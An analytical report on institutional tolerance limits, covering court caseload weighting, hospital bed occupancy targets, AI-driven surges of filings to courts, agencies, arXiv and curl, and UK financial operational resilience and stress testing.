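By the simple formula, the backlog should grow without end. Instead, the officials reported working evenings and weekends, and some said they felt pressure to move cases quickly even when more time might improve the decision. The six-hour day is a judgement about what people can sustain, and they can work longer for a while.

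The weights matter because the number of filings is a poor measure of workload. Forfeitures, such as traffic violations, make up 52.8% of Wisconsin's filings but take only 1% of the time spent on cases. The most serious felonies make up 0.1% of filings but take 7.9% of the time, and one of them takes about as long as a thousand forfeitures.

Wisconsin also shows that heavier cases can offset a fall in their number. Total filings fell by 20% between the 2016 study and the new one, but 17 case weights rose and only three fell.

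| Case type | Change in filings | Minutes per case, 2016 | Minutes per case, 2025 | Change in total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanours | −25% | 38 | 50 | −1% |
| Divorce | −38% | 143 | 193 | −16% |
| Contracts and real estate | −44% | 39 | 76 | +9% |

Changes in case definitions make some comparisons unreliable, but officials gave plausible reasons for the trend. They cited police body camera video, more motions, and more people without lawyers, some of whom file long, unclear documents written with ChatGPT.

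A weighted caseload can still understate the need for staff, because it is based on the time officials spend now rather than the time a case needs. If overloaded judges rush, the measured weights fall, and the formula then produces a lower estimate of how many judges are needed. The National Center for State Courts tries to detect this with surveys and focus groups. In Wisconsin, 37% of the officials who answered the survey said they had done work they did not record, but the advisory committee raised the weights only to include time spent on matters such as search warrants.

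The weights also go out of date. The study recommends updating filings every year but reviewing the weights only every five to seven years. If the 100-case office did the same, it could keep calculating 85% utilisation for years after heavier cases had pushed the true figure to 106%.

### Staffing ratios and the 85% bed rule

A staffing ratio is simpler, but it may not show how much slack a service has. Green gives the example of an emergency room with ten patients an hour, where each provider (a doctor or physician assistant) can treat two. Five providers would match the average demand exactly, and the queue would keep growing. With six, the standard queueing formula for several servers gives an average wait of about 18 minutes, and a seventh would cut it to about five. An emergency room ten times as large, with 60 providers for 100 patients an hour, has the same ratio as the room with six,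 but its average wait would be less than half a minute because random peaks are smaller relative to its size.

The same effect undermines the best-known capacity limit in health care, the rule that hospitals should keep average bed occupancy below 85%. Bain, Taylor and colleagues (2010), in *Myths of ideal hospital occupancy*, trace the rule's use in Australian emergency medicine to a 1999 computer simulation by Bagust and colleagues. The simulation found discernible risks above about 85% occupancy and regular bed shortages at 90% or more. *A New Approach for Understanding International Hospital Bed Numbers* notes that it modelled a pool of 200 beds. A separate queueing calculation for a pool of that size agrees well with the simulation, with about 0.1% of patients turned away at 83% occupancy, 1% at 90% and 3% at 93%.

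Smaller units need a lower maximum occupancy. Slides from the Strategy Unit (2024), an NHS analysis team, describe a children's unit in Greater Manchester with 34 beds and 54% occupancy. In a simple model, all its beds are full 0.1% of the time. Cutting it to 22 beds would raise occupancy to the supposedly ideal 85%, and all the beds would be full 34% of the time.

Pratt and Wood (2021), in *Addressing overestimation and insensitivity in the 85% target for average bed occupancy*, simulated wards using English data on length of stay. Their targets for average occupancy range from 45% to 79% for a 15-bed ward and from 64% to 84% for a 50-bed one, depending on the circumstances. The target also depends on how often a hospital will accept running out of beds. A 25-bed gynaecology ward has a target of 57–58% if it may exceed its capacity on 2% of days, and 62–63% if 5% is allowed. Choosing between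 2% and 5% is a judgement about acceptable harm, as is choosing the 10% injury risk on which many safe speeds are based.

Bain and colleagues object to starting from occupancy because it results from the number of beds, arrivals and lengths of stay. They prefer to choose the number of beds by weighing the cost of an empty bed against the cost of having no bed for a patient. They accept that a hospital with variable demand cannot run close to 100% occupancy for long without patients having trouble getting in, so they dispute the number rather than the existence of a limit.

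Sweden's guidelines set a target bed occupancy of 85% for unplanned care and 95% for planned care, according to *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices*. The higher target for planned care fits Kingman's approximation, since a hospital can make arrivals less variable by scheduling planned patients at regular intervals. But occupancy does not reflect how ill the patients are or how much nursing they need. If the 20 patients in a 25-bed ward become sicker, occupancy stays at 80%, but the nurses can run out of time to care for them.

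## What AI-generated volume has done to courts, agencies and reviewers

Many public services have stayed within their capacity partly because applying is a nuisance. People have to discover that they qualify, understand the rules, write a letter and chase the reply, and some give up. This effort, cost or delay is called friction. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) describe how Boston reduced friction before the AI boom by introducing an app for requesting city services, and reports rose by 33%.

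AI reduces the effort of writing in particular. Suppose an agency has refused someone a €600 payment, and an appeal has a 10% chance of success, so it is worth €60 on average. If the appeal takes five hours to write and the person values their time at €15 an hour, it costs €75 and isn't worth writing. A chatbot that cuts the work to half an hour lowers the cost to €7.50, and the appeal becomes worthwhile. An official might still need two hours to read it and decide. Few people make this calculation explicitly, but Schmitz and colleagues think it often describes the behaviour of a whole population well.

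They call the result agentic flooding, a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and strains a public service. Their definition of an agent includes ordinary chatbots, and in nearly all their examples a person generates text with a chatbot and submits it by hand, even though the name suggests software that files claims on its own.

### A search through 2,288 services

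Schmitz and colleagues looked for flooding in 12 countries. For each country and each of 13 areas of government, such as benefits, tax and courts, they had a language model with web search suggest services that AI might be straining. It suggested 2,288. Language models then researched and reviewed nearly all of these, and a person made the final decision on each one. A service had to meet three conditions:

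- There was a plausible, specific way in which AI could make it cheaper to use.
- An official statement or another good source showed a matching change in demand. Rising numbers alone were not enough.
- The government body itself, or a reputable outside source, attributed the change to AI.

Only 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three criteria, fewer than one in 25 candidates. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of these cases, and in the other 26, only outside sources did. Courts and legal services were the largest group, with 19 cases.

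Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of the 84 cases and more numerous in 60%. Both happened in 50%, so in 34 cases requests became longer or more complex without a recorded increase in number. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Most people seem to have acted in good faith, but in Brazil some tried to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, and organised groups in the United States submitted mass challenges to voter registrations.

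Schmitz and colleagues state that their data can't show how common flooding is or that AI caused any of it. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures for volume over time, and in some of those cases volume starts rising before ChatGPT's release. The sample probably also exaggerates the share of heavier requests, because an official can recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter but not in a form with short fields.

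The study argues that any other explanation would require officials in many countries to have made the same mistake independently. But officials read the same news about AI and may therefore reach for the same explanation when their workload rises. The study is good evidence that many services believe they have this problem. It also found that the strain was moderate so far, with overworked staff and calls for bigger budgets, but no service that had collapsed.

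### Self-represented cases in American federal courts

The best numbers come from *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), a study of more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts. It excludes organised mass litigation and cases brought by prisoners. For about two decades, people without a lawyer accounted for around 11% of the remaining cases. Their share was still 11.4% in fiscal year 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases reached 41,490, up from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023.

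The rise was concentrated in types of case where most of the early work is writing a clear account of what happened, such as civil rights complaints and foreclosures. Patent and securities cases, which need sustained expertise, showed almost no rise. All but six states exceeded their highest count from before the AI period.

Each case also produced more paperwork. Courts record every filing, order and hearing as a docket entry. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. The average rise since late 2022 was 64%, so most of the growth was recent. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, which implies that the number of cases per court rose by about 87% (2.58 / 1.38). Entries also increased in cases where both sides had lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5 per case.

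So far, the courts have kept pace. About the same share of self-represented cases finish within 180 days as before the pandemic. But if nearly twice as many cases arrive and each stays open as long as before, judges have nearly twice as many open at once. Figures on how long cases last would not show whether judges are working longer hours or making hastier decisions.

### Hardship or chatbots?

Shah and Levy argue that the pattern is hard to explain without AI, but they do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. Everyone got access to the same chatbots at the same time, so there is no comparison group.

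Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers another explanation for the rise in self-represented filings. Filings were already rising in 2021, when American households were getting deeper into debt, and people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. The simple types of case tend to involve poorer people than patent and securities cases do. Self-represented filings also rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, after the financial crisis. The reply suggests a political cause as well, since federal agencies dropped many enforcement actions in 2025 and left people to sue for themselves.

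Debt collection fits the data poorly as an explanation for the rise, because it should have produced more defendants without lawyers. Their number fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896, while the number of plaintiffs without lawyers nearly doubled, from 19,705 to 39,167. The change in federal enforcement can't explain the first part of the rise either, since the share had reached 14.5% by September 2024, before the new administration took office. Hardship could still have pushed some plaintiffs to sue without a lawyer, and politics may have added to the jump in 2025. AI probably explains a substantial part of the increase, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

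State courts handle over 90% of American civil litigation, but there is less evidence of AI's effect on them. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that new civil cases rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mostly because of contract disputes. Court administrators don't know whether AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law notes that companies also use AI to file debt collection cases in bulk, so some of the extra work may come from businesses rather than people without lawyers.

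### What AI detectors can show

To check for AI-generated text more directly, Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector called Pangram on 200 federal complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019–2022. The share flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026.

Georgetown Law objects that detectors often flag writing by non-native English speakers and miss AI text that someone has paraphrased. It also says all 1,600 complaints came from self-represented people, but the sample includes complaints written by lawyers and probably over-represents these. The 2019–2022 result answers much of the concern about false alarms, because non-native speakers would also have written some of the complaints from those years. Missed AI text is a bigger problem, and it would make the 18% figure too low.

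In November 2026, *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. Legal writing is difficult for detectors because lawyers use a narrow vocabulary and many standard phrases, and commercial detectors may have had little of it in their training data.

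The Stanford researchers calibrated the detectors on filings from before ChatGPT and on filings almost certainly written with AI, which came from cases where judges had criticised someone for citing court decisions that don't exist. With the calibrated detectors, they found signs of AI help in almost none of the Santa Clara complaints from 2022 and in over a third of those they examined from 2026. These figures should be more reliable than uncalibrated ones, although people who submit invented citations may use AI more carelessly than others do.

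A detector's estimate of how much text is AI-generated means little unless the researcher has tested the same settings on similar documents from before 2022. Even a perfect detector couldn't show whether AI has led to more court cases, because someone who would have sued anyway may now use a chatbot to write the complaint.

### Two floods outside government

arXiv is a website where scientists post papers, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators check each submission. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announcing arXiv's response, explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, so moderators only had to restrain a few people.

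Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month and three under consideration at once. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. According to Gault (2026), arXiv had already stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for submitting AI slop. Submissions kept growing despite these measures.

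Submissions also grew after the cap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October, 4% more than in September. Because October has an extra day, the daily rate rose by only about 1%, compared with the average monthly growth of about 3% needed to double in two years. The cap may have slowed the growth slightly, but one month of data is too little to tell.

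Total submissions may also be the wrong thing to measure. Gault quotes the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, who blames a small proportion of authors for taking up much of the moderators' time and delaying good papers by days or weeks. The cap could help with that even if total submissions keep rising. But it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Five co-authors could submit ten papers a month between them. Avasthi (2026) objects that even rejected papers count towards the limit, and that volunteers' available hours now determine how much science enters the record.

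People who maintain open-source software have a similar problem with reports of security flaws. During 2025, curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, received many AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. The project had been paying people who found real flaws, and it ended the payments on 1 February 2026. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg, the lead developer, writes that the junk has since disappeared but that reports arrive at about twice the rate of 2025. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he says that by May the team was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. Ending the payments may have driven away the junk, but AI tools were also improving, so it is hard to know which mattered more.

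AI vulnerability reports take hours to days each to handle, and the good ones take longer, according to Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). AI is better at finding bugs than at judging whether they matter for security, several people often report the same bug, and few reports include a fix. If each report takes one person eight hours on average and seven arrive each week, the curl team spends 56 hours a week assessing them. According to *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026), a blog post by the software company Pinggy, the team has seven maintainers and closed the inbox for five weeks from 1 July.

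Some critics of AI tell the project to ignore these reports. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, replies that they are typically accurate and that leaving real flaws unfixed would make users vulnerable. Other projects have similar trouble. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which large projects were hit hardest and their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern. In etn.se's *New problem*, maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js back up curl's account.

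A filter for bad submissions would therefore help arXiv more than it would now help curl. If AI keeps getting better at writing, more services may end up in curl's position, with too many requests that deserve a proper answer.

### Comparing the responses

Governments had responded to flooding in 56% of the 84 cases, mostly with small measures such as guidance on using AI. In 14 cases they added friction, in 13 they redesigned part of the service, and in 21 they introduced their own AI tools. Schmitz and colleagues did not measure how well these responses worked, but they expect them to be sufficient because similar measures contained earlier surges. The table combines their assessment with what the cases above suggest.

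| Response | Speed | Effect on workload | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Fast if the service already takes payments | Fewer requests, but each is as long as before | People with little money |
| Caps per person | Fast if the service knows who is applying | Large only if a few people send most requests | People with many valid requests |
| Identity checks | Fast where digital identity exists, otherwise years | Stops fake names and makes caps enforceable | People without documents or digital skills |
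| Redesigned forms | Weeks for a page limit, years for a new system | Can make requests both fewer and shorter | People whose situation doesn't fit the form |
| AI for processing | Fast for single steps, slow for whole decisions | Raises capacity | Nobody directly, though errors may hurt some applicants |

A fee can put back the cost that AI removed. In the earlier example, a €60 fee would raise the cost of the weak appeal to €67.50, and the person would again not appeal. It would also stop someone with a 90% chance of winning €600 who doesn't have €60 to spare this month. If the agency refunded the fee to people who win, it would cost the strong appellant €6 on average and the weak one €54, which would still deter the weak appeal, but both would have to pay the €60 up front. Many jurisdictions also prohibit fees for welfare applications. Existing fees haven't been much of an obstacle in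 American federal courts, where filing a case costs $405 and self-represented filings have still nearly doubled.

Caps on submissions per person suit arXiv better than they would suit those courts. A preliminary analysis by Shah and Levy suggests that existing filers are filing somewhat more, but that most of the increase comes from people who hadn't filed before. A limit of two lawsuits a year would barely affect someone suing for the first time. A cap also wouldn't help in the 34 cases where requests became heavier but not more numerous.

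Identity checks mainly help enforce other measures, since a cap on applications per person is easy to evade if one person can apply under ten names. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, though its quality varies widely. arXiv's endorsement rule works similarly by requiring an established author to vouch for a new one, and it is hardest on newcomers who don't know anyone in the field.

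Among these options, redesigned forms deal most directly with long documents. A German court that accepted at most 20 pages would not have to read 4,000, although some complicated cases need more than 20. Good forms can also make applying easier for people who never used a chatbot. But the redesigns in the dataset were all small, such as a South Korean service for checking that a case number is real. Major ones often need new laws and cooperation between agencies.

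Using AI to process requests is the only one of the five responses that directly adds capacity. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested an assistant for cases in which a court rules for the plaintiff because the defendant never replied. It checks the case file against the legal requirements and cites the passages it relies on, so a person can verify each point. In a study with 66 law students, it reduced errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34% on requirements that involve a lot of searching through documents, and helped less on others. A 34% time saving would let staff do about 50% more of that work in the same hours (1 / 0.66), which would not fully offset an increase as large as the 158% rise in docket entries that Shah and Levy found. Under guidance from 2024, federal judges also can't currently use AI to draft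 opinions.

Courts have also tried penalties for careless use of AI. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports a worldwide count of more than 1,200 cases in which courts punished people for AI-generated errors, about 800 of them in the United States. One Oregon lawyer had to pay $109,700. The rate of such cases was still rising in April 2026, so the penalties don't seem to have deterred many people. They also don't address filings that are long but accurate.

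### Overdue access to rights

Georgetown Law's strongest objection is to the word "burden". People without lawyers have found a tool they can afford, and Georgetown Law considers it wrong to blame them for the strain on courts when companies file so many of the cases. On this view, the old workload was artificially low because many people had given up on valid claims.

There is good evidence that difficult application procedures keep people from claiming what they are owed, and some governments knowingly tolerate or even maintain them. Britain's welfare department bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. If AI helps the remaining eligible people claim too, the budget will be too small, but only because it depended on them not applying.

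Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt collection cases in Los Angeles in which the court had ruled for the company by default because the defendant did not take part. In 4% of them, major defects should have prevented the judgment entirely, and in another 10% the court should have awarded less. A defendant with a chatbot might have noticed these problems. Contesting those cases would have added to the court's workload, but it would also have prevented wrong judgments.

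AI may also make some cases easier to handle. A federal judge interviewed in *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) finds AI-assisted filings easier to rule on, and many other judges reportedly agree. A clear ten-page complaint can take less time than two confusing handwritten pages.

Among self-represented lawsuits that ended within 180 days, settlements and dismissals by a judge both more than doubled. Settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to over 2,500. The share that ended in a loss or dismissal fell slightly, from 79% to 76%, so there is no sign that AI has attracted weaker cases than before. Outright wins remain below 1%.

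The German social courts are a less encouraging example. People there appeal more often because it has become easy, but there is no evidence that they are more likely to succeed. If an office can't add staff, each hopeless appeal delays someone with a good one, who may be just as poor. It would be hard to argue that the surge in such an office gives everyone in the queue a right they were long owed.

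An agency could check which description fits by comparing the success rates of new and old claims, provided staff have time to judge both properly. If the new claims succeed as often, the friction was probably keeping out people with valid claims, and the fair response is to add capacity. Congress largely controls that decision for American federal courts, and it has added few district judgeships since 1990.

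## Maximum tolerable outages and stress tests in finance

When a bank's payment service fails, most customers can manage for an hour but not for a week. UK regulators require banks, insurers and some other financial firms to decide how long an outage can last before the harm becomes intolerable, and to make sure they can restore the service within that time. The rules took effect on 31 March 2022, and firms had until 31 March 2025 to comply in full.

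The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, tries to keep banks and insurers sound, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects customers and markets. The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/21 and the FCA's *Building operational resilience* (2021) set out much the same steps for firms. A firm lists its important business services, meaning those that people outside the firm rely on, which excludes payroll. For each service, it sets an impact tolerance, the maximum disruption it must be able to stay within, always including a length of time. It then maps the people, technology, buildings and suppliers behind the service, and tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios.

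### Who chooses the limit

The PRA tells firms to assume that a disruption will happen and to ignore its cause and probability when they set the tolerance. A bank can therefore set a tolerance for a service that has never failed. Safe System design likewise starts from the assumption that drivers will make mistakes.

The main difference is that each firm chooses its own limit. The PRA suggests that a firm imagine a service being down for longer and longer until the outage would threaten the firm, its policyholders or the financial system. In one of its examples, a firm that looks after securities for investors judges that disruption would harm customers after six hours and threaten the firm's soundness after eight, so the same service can have one tolerance for protecting customers and another for protecting the firm.

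Firms have an incentive to set longer tolerances because they are cheaper to meet. A bank judges how much delay its customers can bear and also pays for faster recovery, whereas the human body's tolerance of a crash doesn't depend on who pays for the barrier. Boards must approve the tolerances and supervisors can challenge them, which limits this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

For some services, the authorities set the limit themselves. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024) explains that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee expects the financial system to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due, even during a severe disruption. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, also asks firms to analyse how much technology disruption they can tolerate, but prescribes more of the details.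 EU rules give clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, at most two hours to recover their critical functions.

### A payment service with a 90-minute limit

Suppose a bank receives 1,200 payment instructions an hour between 8:00 and 16:00 and must send them all by 18:00. Its systems can process 2,000 an hour. If they fail at 10:00, the bank still has 7,200 of the day's payments to send, which takes 3.6 hours. The service must be back by 14:24, so the outage can last at most 4 hours and 24 minutes.

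The PRA wants tolerances to hold at peak times too. On the bank's busiest day, 2,100 instructions arrive each hour, or 16,800 in total. Processing them takes 8.4 of the 10 hours between 8:00 and 18:00, which leaves 96 minutes. The bank sets its impact tolerance at 90 minutes.

Next, it maps what the service depends on: the payment software, the cloud provider that runs it, the staff who approve large payments, and Swift, the network that carries messages between banks. (Swift had an outage of its own in July 2024 that disrupted wholesale payments in the UK, according to the Bank of England's *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework*.) The bank then tests how long recovery would take:

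| Scenario | Recovery | Time needed | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main data centre loses power | Switch to standby site | 40 minutes | Yes |
| Cloud provider fails | Switch to second provider | 80 minutes | Yes, barely |
| Attacker corrupts payment records | Rebuild from clean backup | 9 hours | No |

The bank can't solve the last case by switching the service back on early, because it might then pay the wrong people. Under the PRA's rules, a service running on unreliable data is still outside its tolerance. The bank could instead build a faster way to restore clean records, or a separate channel for the few payments that can't wait.

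Banks could also reduce the harm an outage does by giving customers credit, so that they can keep buying things while payments are down. Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, described this in a May 2026 speech as a lesson the Bank learned from a 2022 test of corrupted retail payment data. The credit works a bit like a crumple zone, since the failure still happens but less of it reaches people.

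The tolerance applies to each disruption separately, regardless of how often disruptions occur. If the payment service failed for 80 minutes every week, the bank would never exceed its 90-minute limit, yet customers would be without the service for 69 hours a year. Other rules on managing risk would presumably cover this.

### Choosing scenarios that haven't happened

According to the PRA, firms can base scenarios on incidents and near misses at their own company, at other financial firms and in other industries. They can make a scenario more severe by removing more of the resources on the map, or by removing one for longer. A firm with a good map can therefore design a severe test without waiting for a severe incident, much as a grid operator deletes a power line from a computer model.

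The word "plausible" means firms must still make some of the judgements about probability that the tolerance leaves out. The PRA doesn't expect firms to stay within tolerance in every conceivable disaster, and gives the loss of power or telecommunications as an example where some could not. A firm that considers a scenario implausible has less reason to prepare for it. To counter this, the PRA asks firms to include scenarios in which they expect to fail, and boards must be able to explain why any such failure is acceptable.

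The Bank also runs sector-wide tests. Oakes explains that its Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test usually starts from a cyberattack and assumes the defences have already failed, so that firms concentrate on recovery. The 2024 scenario cut firms off from the system that settles trades in government debt, and the 2026 scenario is a worldwide failure at a cloud provider. The test is voluntary and desk-based, with firms reporting what they would do. In a companion exercise, about 40 of the most important firms work through the scenario together as it unfolds.

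### Bank stress tests and lenient scenarios

Supervisors have more experience with tests of bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The tolerance limit is a minimum ratio of capital to assets, with riskier assets counting for more, and the load is a hypothetical recession. Suppose the minimum is 7%, and a bank has £14 billion of capital and £100 billion of risk-weighted assets. In the recession, unemployment doubles, house prices collapse, and the bank loses £5 billion after counting its income. If its risk-weighted assets stay the same, its ratio falls from 14% to 9%, and it passes because it is still above the minimum.

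The recession in a stress test doesn't have to resemble an earlier one. The Bank of England has generally made its scenarios harsher after a boom, when risks have built up but recent losses are low. Business Recorder's *UK banks can handle financial unrest amid AI fears* reports that, after the 2025 test, the Bank concluded that banks could keep supporting growth even if conditions were "materially worse than expected". Oakes credits the capital rebuilt since the financial crisis with helping banks through the pandemic and later shocks. But governments also supported borrowers on a huge scale during the pandemic, so it tested banks less severely than the fall in output suggests.

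A pass means little if the scenario is too mild or tests for the wrong danger. In July 2010, European supervisors tested 91 banks and failed only seven, which together needed €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later, Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The test had counted losses on government bonds that banks held for trading, but not on the much larger holdings they planned to keep.

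Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the 2011 test comfortably but needed a rescue that October because it had run short of funding, which a capital test doesn't measure. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's 2022 scenario combined a deep recession with very low interest rates, whereas Silicon Valley Bank lost money on its bonds because rates rose. The bank was not yet due to take the test, but if it had passed, regulators would have learned little about the danger it faced from rising rates.

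A reverse stress test avoids some of this by starting from failure. The bank in the example can lose £7 billion before it reaches the floor, so its managers ask what could cause a loss that large. They may still overlook something, but they can't get a reassuring answer just by choosing a mild recession. The same method works for the payment service, where managers would look for anything that could take more than 90 minutes to fix.

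### What supervisors found after the deadline

In *UK Deposit Takers Supervision* (January 2026), Gerken and Wallis told the heads of British banks to improve their testing, after the PRA had reviewed firms' work for the 2025 deadline. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Operational resilience* (March 2026) reports good progress, including investment in standby data centres and in backups that nobody can alter. It also reports that many firms would find it hard to stay within tolerance after a severe cyberattack or a major failure at a supplier. The rules were meant to cover such scenarios, so many firms had not reached the standard a year after the deadline.

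Some firms' self-assessments were too confident. According to the law firm Covington's (2026) summary of the FCA's detailed findings, some firms said they could recover from any scenario but had no evidence that they had tested this sufficiently. Others had mapped mainly their IT, leaving out staff or suppliers, or had never tried out their crisis communication plans.

Two real outages provide some evidence of how firms cope. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, according to FStech's *FCA tells financial firms to increase operational resilience after CrowdStrike chaos*. The Financial Conduct Authority's *CrowdStrike outage* found minimal harm to consumers of financial services. Firms that had mapped their services knew which to restore first, and those that had rehearsed several services failing at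 once also benefited.

That is encouraging, but the FCA was assessing its own rules and gave no figures comparing prepared firms with unprepared ones. Well-managed firms may both draw better maps and recover faster, without the maps causing the faster recovery. CrowdStrike also withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, which an attacker would not have done.

The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025 was more visible to British bank customers. A fault at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, disrupted Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, all part of one group. The Independent reported 6,925 complaints about Lloyds on the website Downdetector at 9:31 that morning. The banks were working again after several hours, according to IET, the engineering institution's news service. An outage of that length would be well within a 24-hour tolerance but far outside a 90-minute one. Firms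 don't have to publish their tolerances, so customers can't tell whether the banks met theirs.

Even if every bank stays within its own limit, the limits may be too long when several banks fail together. Suppose a bank sets a 24-hour limit for card payment outages because most of its customers also have a card from another bank. If both banks use the same cloud provider, the second card may fail too, and customers could run out of ways to pay within hours. The Bank of England lists concentration and common weaknesses among the reasons resilient firms don't guarantee a resilient system.

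One response is to regulate the suppliers. Since January 2025, the UK Treasury has been able to designate a company as a critical third party, which lets financial regulators supervise its services to the sector. Computer Weekly reported that the Treasury had apparently not designated Amazon by the time of the outage, and members of parliament wrote that day to ask why, according to Vixio's *MPs Press UK Treasury On Delays To Critical Third Parties Regime*. A month after the outage, the EU named 19 critical providers under its own act, including Amazon. In July 2026, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) still stressed the need to put the British regime into operation.

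### Questions about AI providers

Oakes points out that most banks buy their most capable AI models from outside the financial sector. Gerken and Wallis warn that AI can increase firms' reliance on a few suppliers. They expect firms to know the whole chain behind each important service, including their suppliers' suppliers, and to have tested plans for replacing a supplier that fails suddenly. Where possible, firms should run their own tests instead of relying on a supplier's assurances.

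Those expectations could be hard to meet for an AI model that does a lot of work. Suppose the bank in the earlier example uses one to check every payment against lists of sanctioned people, and on the busiest day it makes 2,100 checks an hour. If a person can make 20 an hour, the bank would need 105 trained people on standby to replace it. A second AI provider would be cheaper, but it would help only if it didn't depend on the same cloud company or the same underlying model, and if the bank had already tested its accuracy.

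AI also makes recovery times harder to meet. In July, the Bank of England expected that AI would find and exploit software flaws faster, so firms would have to install fixes more often and more quickly. Each fix can cause an outage, as CrowdStrike's update did. After that outage, the FCA advised firms to test updates first and release them in stages, which takes time that attackers could use. Firms therefore have to keep weighing the risk of a bad update against the risk of a late one as both risks change.

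By November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* described AI as connecting firms more closely through shared technologies and providers. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank's 2027 operational stress test will include a scenario involving the most capable AI models. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected these models' cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The regulators are also consulting until 26 February 2027 on cybersecurity guidance that explains existing requirements and adds no new rules.

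As AI improves attackers' abilities, the bank may be less able to recover within its 90-minute tolerance, but it has no reason to lengthen the tolerance, because customers can't wait any longer for a payment than before. The PRA accepts that rapid technological change may be a reason for a firm to miss its tolerance, because improvements take time. If AI keeps advancing at its present rate, firms could rely on that exception for years.

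## Do institutions have stable tolerance limits?

A bank chooses how long its payment service may be down, whereas researchers had to estimate how severe a crash people can survive. The human body's tolerance limit is useful to road designers because of four properties:

- Engineers can measure the damaging quantity, which in a crash is delta-v.
- Harm rises predictably with that quantity.
- The limit changes more slowly than the threat. Traffic can double in a few decades while people's bones stay about as strong.
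- The limit doesn't depend on what people expect. A driver who fears that everyone else is about to crash is no easier to injure.

The body doesn't pass these tests perfectly, since older people tolerate less, but designers can allow for that with a cautious limit. Other systems do less well:

| System | Can people measure the damaging quantity? | Does harm rise predictably? | Does the limit change more slowly than the threat? | Is it independent of expectations? |
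|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human body | Yes, as delta-v | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power line | Yes, as current | Yes, through heat and sag | Yes, if someone trims the trees | Yes |
| Market | Partly, since prices are visible but traders' plans are not | No | No, liquidity can vanish in minutes | No |
| Court | Partly, as minutes of work | Delay does, but errors may not | Often, since adding judges takes years | Mostly |
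| Public trust | Only through surveys | No | No, one scandal can change it | No, trust is itself an expectation |

The court is the hardest to classify because some of its limits are nearly as firm as a power line's, but its managers can change others.

### What an overloaded office can't change

Some of an institution's limits come from the people who work there. A caseworker who goes from 40 hours a week to 60 gets at most 50% more done, and has few hours left to add. Adults read English at roughly 240 words a minute. At 300 words a page, one of the 4,000-page letters sent to German social courts would take about 83 hours to read once, if German readers are about as fast. An official can skim the letter or ask an AI model for a summary, unless the law requires a person to read all of it.

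Cash is a firm limit too, at least on a given day. Fortune (2023) reported that Silicon Valley Bank ended 9 March 2023 with a cash balance of minus $958 million. A bank in that position can't pay the next customer unless it borrows money.

A legal deadline can set a definite limit for delays that build up gradually. Suppose an office closes 100 cases a week, takes them in order, and must decide each one within four weeks. It can meet that deadline only if it has no more than about 400 open cases. If the backlog reaches 450, managers know that the newest applicants will get late decisions, even though none of those deadlines has passed.

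Delay and recovery time after a setback also rise sharply as an office approaches full utilisation. If a computer failure leaves the same office with 100 extra cases, it clears them in about 5 weeks when 80 new cases arrive each week, 20 weeks when 95 arrive, and almost two years when 99 arrive.

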